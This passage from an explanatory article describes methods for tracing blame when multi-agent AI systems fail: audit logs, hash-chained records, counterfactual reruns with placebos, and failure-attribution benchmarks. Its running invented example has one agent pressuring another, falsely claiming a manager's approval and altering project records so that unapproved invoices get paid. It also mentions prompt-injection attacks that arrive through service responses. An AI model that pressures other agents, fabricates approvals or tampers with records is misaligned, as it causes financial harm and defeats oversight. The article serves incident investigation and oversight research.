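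Withdrawing A can also appear to fix the problem completely while leaving B just as susceptible to pressure. In the second case of the invented figures given earlier, the careless B paid 81% of unapproved invoices under pressure from A and 3% without it, while a careful B paid 11% under pressure. If A pressed B over every such invoice, withdrawing A would cut the rate to 3%, and retraining B would cut it only to 11%. But the rate stays at 3% only if nobody else presses B. Once other senders press it over slightly more than one unapproved invoice in ten, the firm would have done better to retrain B and leave A alone. An engineer can catch this mistake by testing the repaired system with pushy messages from other senders.

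Sometimes neither agent is at fault. In the attack on Hugging Face, a flaw in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that decides whether a failure came from the agent or from a defective task. With its best model, which could run code and tests, the system agreed with human judges nearly as well as the judges agreed with each other. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

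### Recovering who sent what

An investigator starts by reconstructing the chain of requests and messages behind the harmful action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a log that doesn't allow this. Agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on, and the add-on calls an online service that returns sensitive data. The log includes B's call to the service, but not A's request or the system's choice of the add-on while it was running, so B appears to have acted alone.

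Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log avoids this problem. Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain is in the log. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chain that an auditor can recover. Suppose ten payments each passed from a manager through A and B to the payment tool, a chain of four. If the log has the whole chain for six payments but only B and the tool for the other four, completeness is 60% and depth is 3.2. If the log leaves out only the manager every time, completeness is 0% and depth is 3, but the log would still show A's part. To separate A from B, the investigator needs to know which links are missing as well as how many. When several agents produce a result jointly, the auditor has to recover a network instead of a chain.

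Logs made while agents are running tend to point to B. Nian and colleagues say that these logs often capture the agent that carried out an action more reliably than the agents that led up to it. This is true of their own tool, Aegis, which checks and records each tool call before it happens and adds about 8 milliseconds. Aegis also links every entry to the previous one with a hash, a short code computed from the contents, so changing an old entry breaks the later links. This would matter in the invoice case, because A keeps the project records and could otherwise alter them.

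If the log is missing, developers may still be able to tell which agent wrote what, if they prepared for it. Another of the group's tools puts a hidden statistical signal into each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. After the researchers removed every agent identifier, its accuracy at naming agents was only 22% to 24%, but the alternatives reached no more than about 4%.

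### Finding the decisive step

The investigator then looks for the step where the run went wrong. *ReCast* (2026) gives a definition in terms of corrections. Keep everything before step *t* as it was, replace the action at *t* with a correct one, and let the system continue. If it now succeeds, *t* was a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest decisive error:

t* = the smallest t at which a correction turns failure into success

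Whether this rule picks A or B can depend on details that have little to do with which system needs correcting. Suppose A sends one pushy message, and correcting either that message or B's decision would have prevented the payment. The rule picks A's message because it came first. Now suppose A sends four such messages, any three of which would have been enough to cause the payment. Correcting one message changes nothing, so the rule picks B's decision, even though A put more pressure on B than in the first case.

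Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, instead looks for the last step at which a fresh decision could still have prevented the failure. In the pressure case, that step is B's decision to skip the check, however many messages A sent. The payment command comes later, but B has already decided by then. Both rules are reasonable, and they identify different agents when A sends only one message. It is safer to treat the decisive step as a starting point for experiments than as a verdict.

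### Running it again

To test a suspect step, the investigator restores the system to the moment before it, changes one thing and lets the system continue. Shah lists five possible changes: letting the agent decide again, forcing it to take a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and switching to another model. Combining two of these, deleting A's messages from the history and replacing B with a more careful model, gives the crossed comparison of contexts and models described earlier.

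The investigator has to do each rerun many times because B's choices are partly random. If B pays on 4 of 5 reruns, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 38% to 96%. If it pays on 81 of 100, the interval narrows to about 72% to 88%.

Rerunning can change the result by itself, because B gets another chance to decide. Suppose the investigator goes back to a harmless "good morning" from A and has A write it again, changing nothing else. The careless B paid in the original run but pays in only 81% of the reruns, so the greeting wrongly appears to account for a 19-point difference. Shah's rule deals with this by choosing the latest step that makes a difference. Another solution is a placebo, a second set of reruns from the same point with the original action left in place.

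Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used a placebo to test how well 13 leading models could diagnose failures. The failures came from small models doing back-office work for an invented online shop, such as paying refunds. For each of 62 failed runs, the model being tested read the whole record and replaced one action. The original agent then carried on by itself five times. The score was

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

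When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed it unchanged, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, a diagnosis could have been credited with those recoveries. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, but no model was reliably better than another, and there were 5 failures that no model could repair.

One of these runs shows that a wrong diagnosis can make an agent fail more often. The agent had paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but had not sent him a satisfactory email. Seven of the models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared to once with the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed every time, whereas it had succeeded three times out of five when that refund was left unchanged.

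Each run in *ReplayRCA* involved only one agent, so the scores don't reveal how well a model could tell A's fault from B's.

### What a rerun assumes

An investigator can learn about the original failure from a rerun only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether it does, using 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random and a fixed program replaced the language model. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference.

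The final result was the same in every condition, so it is still unclear how much such differences would affect an agent like B. The experiment does show that agreement between reruns isn't enough and the investigator should also compare an unedited rerun with the original.

How closely the reruns have to match the original run depends on the question. To explain one particular payment, the investigator needs the same random events. To estimate how often B pays, the investigator only needs each result to have the same chance as before. Even this is hard to guarantee if B runs on another company's servers. Shah points out that a hosted model can vary even at its least random setting, because the results of its arithmetic depend on how the servers group requests. The company may also have changed or withdrawn the model since the incident, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the attack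 on Hugging Face. A model on the investigator's own computer can replay exactly with a fixed seed.

A's influence can also persist in the environment. Suppose A tells B that the manager approved the invoice and also marks it as approved in the project records. If the investigator deletes only the message, B may find the false record and pay anyway, which would make A look harmless. The investigator has to restore the state from before A changed the record, or correct both the message and the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test called ChainSWE, in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when the code was reset to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they inherited the code as earlier work had left it.

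As in the earlier calculations, the investigator also has to choose between letting A adapt and holding its later messages fixed. Fixed messages come from a recording, so they may include answers to questions that B no longer asks. Either way, the payment tool has to be simulated, or the firm could lose another 10,000 dollars on each run.

The investigator can also keep A's message the same and change only its apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If B is similar, A's false claims could do more damage when the software files them among B's own notes, and relabelling them might be an easy fix.

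### How well models can read a failure from the log

Reruns are slow and need a saved state, so most automatic methods have a model read the log and identify the agent and step at fault. The standard test, Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025), is a collection of failed multi-agent runs, each labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original accuracies for identifying the decisive step were 25.5% on one part of the collection and 8.8% on the other.

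Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given each hand-crafted log all at once, identified the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9% of the time. It often identified the right agent for the wrong reason. Knowing the agent may be enough to decide whether to withdraw A, but someone retraining B needs to know which of its behaviors to change.

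*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best step accuracy so far on the logs from automatically generated groups of agents. The table compares this method with earlier ones, in percent.

| Method and model | Step, generated | Agent, generated | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log, Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 67.2 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
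| RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6 | Not given | 22.4 | Not given |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek V3.2 | 45.6 | 68.8 | 29.3 | 72.4 |
| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 55.2 | 71.2 | 29.3 | 63.8 |

The method first turns the log into a graph, with an arrow wherever a later piece of work reused an earlier one in a way connected to the failure. A model then follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to the earlier work only if it can confirm from the log that the later work contains the error the arrow describes. The method suits the false-report case, where B repeats A's error, better than the pressure case, where A's messages may contain no error for B to repeat. Its lead over RAFFLES is also small, at four or five of the 125 logs.

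Some apparent failures may come from the labels, since analysts can reasonably disagree about which step was decisive. Labels can also make a method look better than it is. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif in which simply naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the datasets they examined.

*Who&When Pro*, a larger successor, avoids disputes over labels by creating the failures. Its developers replayed successful runs exactly up to some point and then inserted an error, producing 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already do almost as well as they can on them. The multi-agent runs are harder, but each still has a single planted error, so they don't cover cases such as a payment that needed both A's pressure and B's weakness, where there is no single culprit to find.

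Reading logs can also lead an engineer to repair the wrong channel. In ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test cases they could classify used that channel, so its share of successful attacks doesn't show that it is more dangerous. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the behaviour it targeted, they found no clear difference between services and local files.

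An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports gains of 4.8% to 14.2% when existing groups of agents received feedback from a model trained to trace failures.

Developers could also put such a model in the channel to stop bad actions before they happen. Canale and Soulis let five models watch runs live and replace one irreversible action, such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the better models at diagnosing failures afterwards, was the weakest of the five at intervening live. On the same failing runs, it raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could see the whole run and by 30.6 points when it had to act during the run. So a model that can explain what A did to B may still be bad at supervising them.

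### Causes that leave no message

A complete log of the false-report case would contain A's claim that the manager had approved the invoice, but not the reason A made it. A might have misread a record, made up an answer to be helpful, or wanted the payment to go through, and each would call for a different correction to A. The investigator can also rerun A with records that are clear, ambiguous or missing. If A claims approval only when the record is ambiguous, better records may be enough. If A claims approval even when the record clearly shows that the manager refused, B shouldn't depend on A for approvals at all. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents usually leave out an agent's written reasoning, because companies contribute voluntarily and may consider it sensitive. That reasoning would help, though it can omit what influenced the agent.

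In the training case, a rerun can clear A's messages from that day, but not the records A wrote a year earlier. An investigator who stopped after the rerun might still retrain B, which would be the right repair for the current version. But if A keeps writing sample records, the next version of B could learn the same habit.

Finding that kind of cause requires access to the training as well as the log. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations into the root cause and into whether a developer's planned fixes address it, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and, for the most thorough investigations, remove parts of that data to see what changes. For B, that last step would mean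 training another version without A's records, or using training-data attribution to estimate the result. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and the firm would need a way to check B's payments in the meantime.
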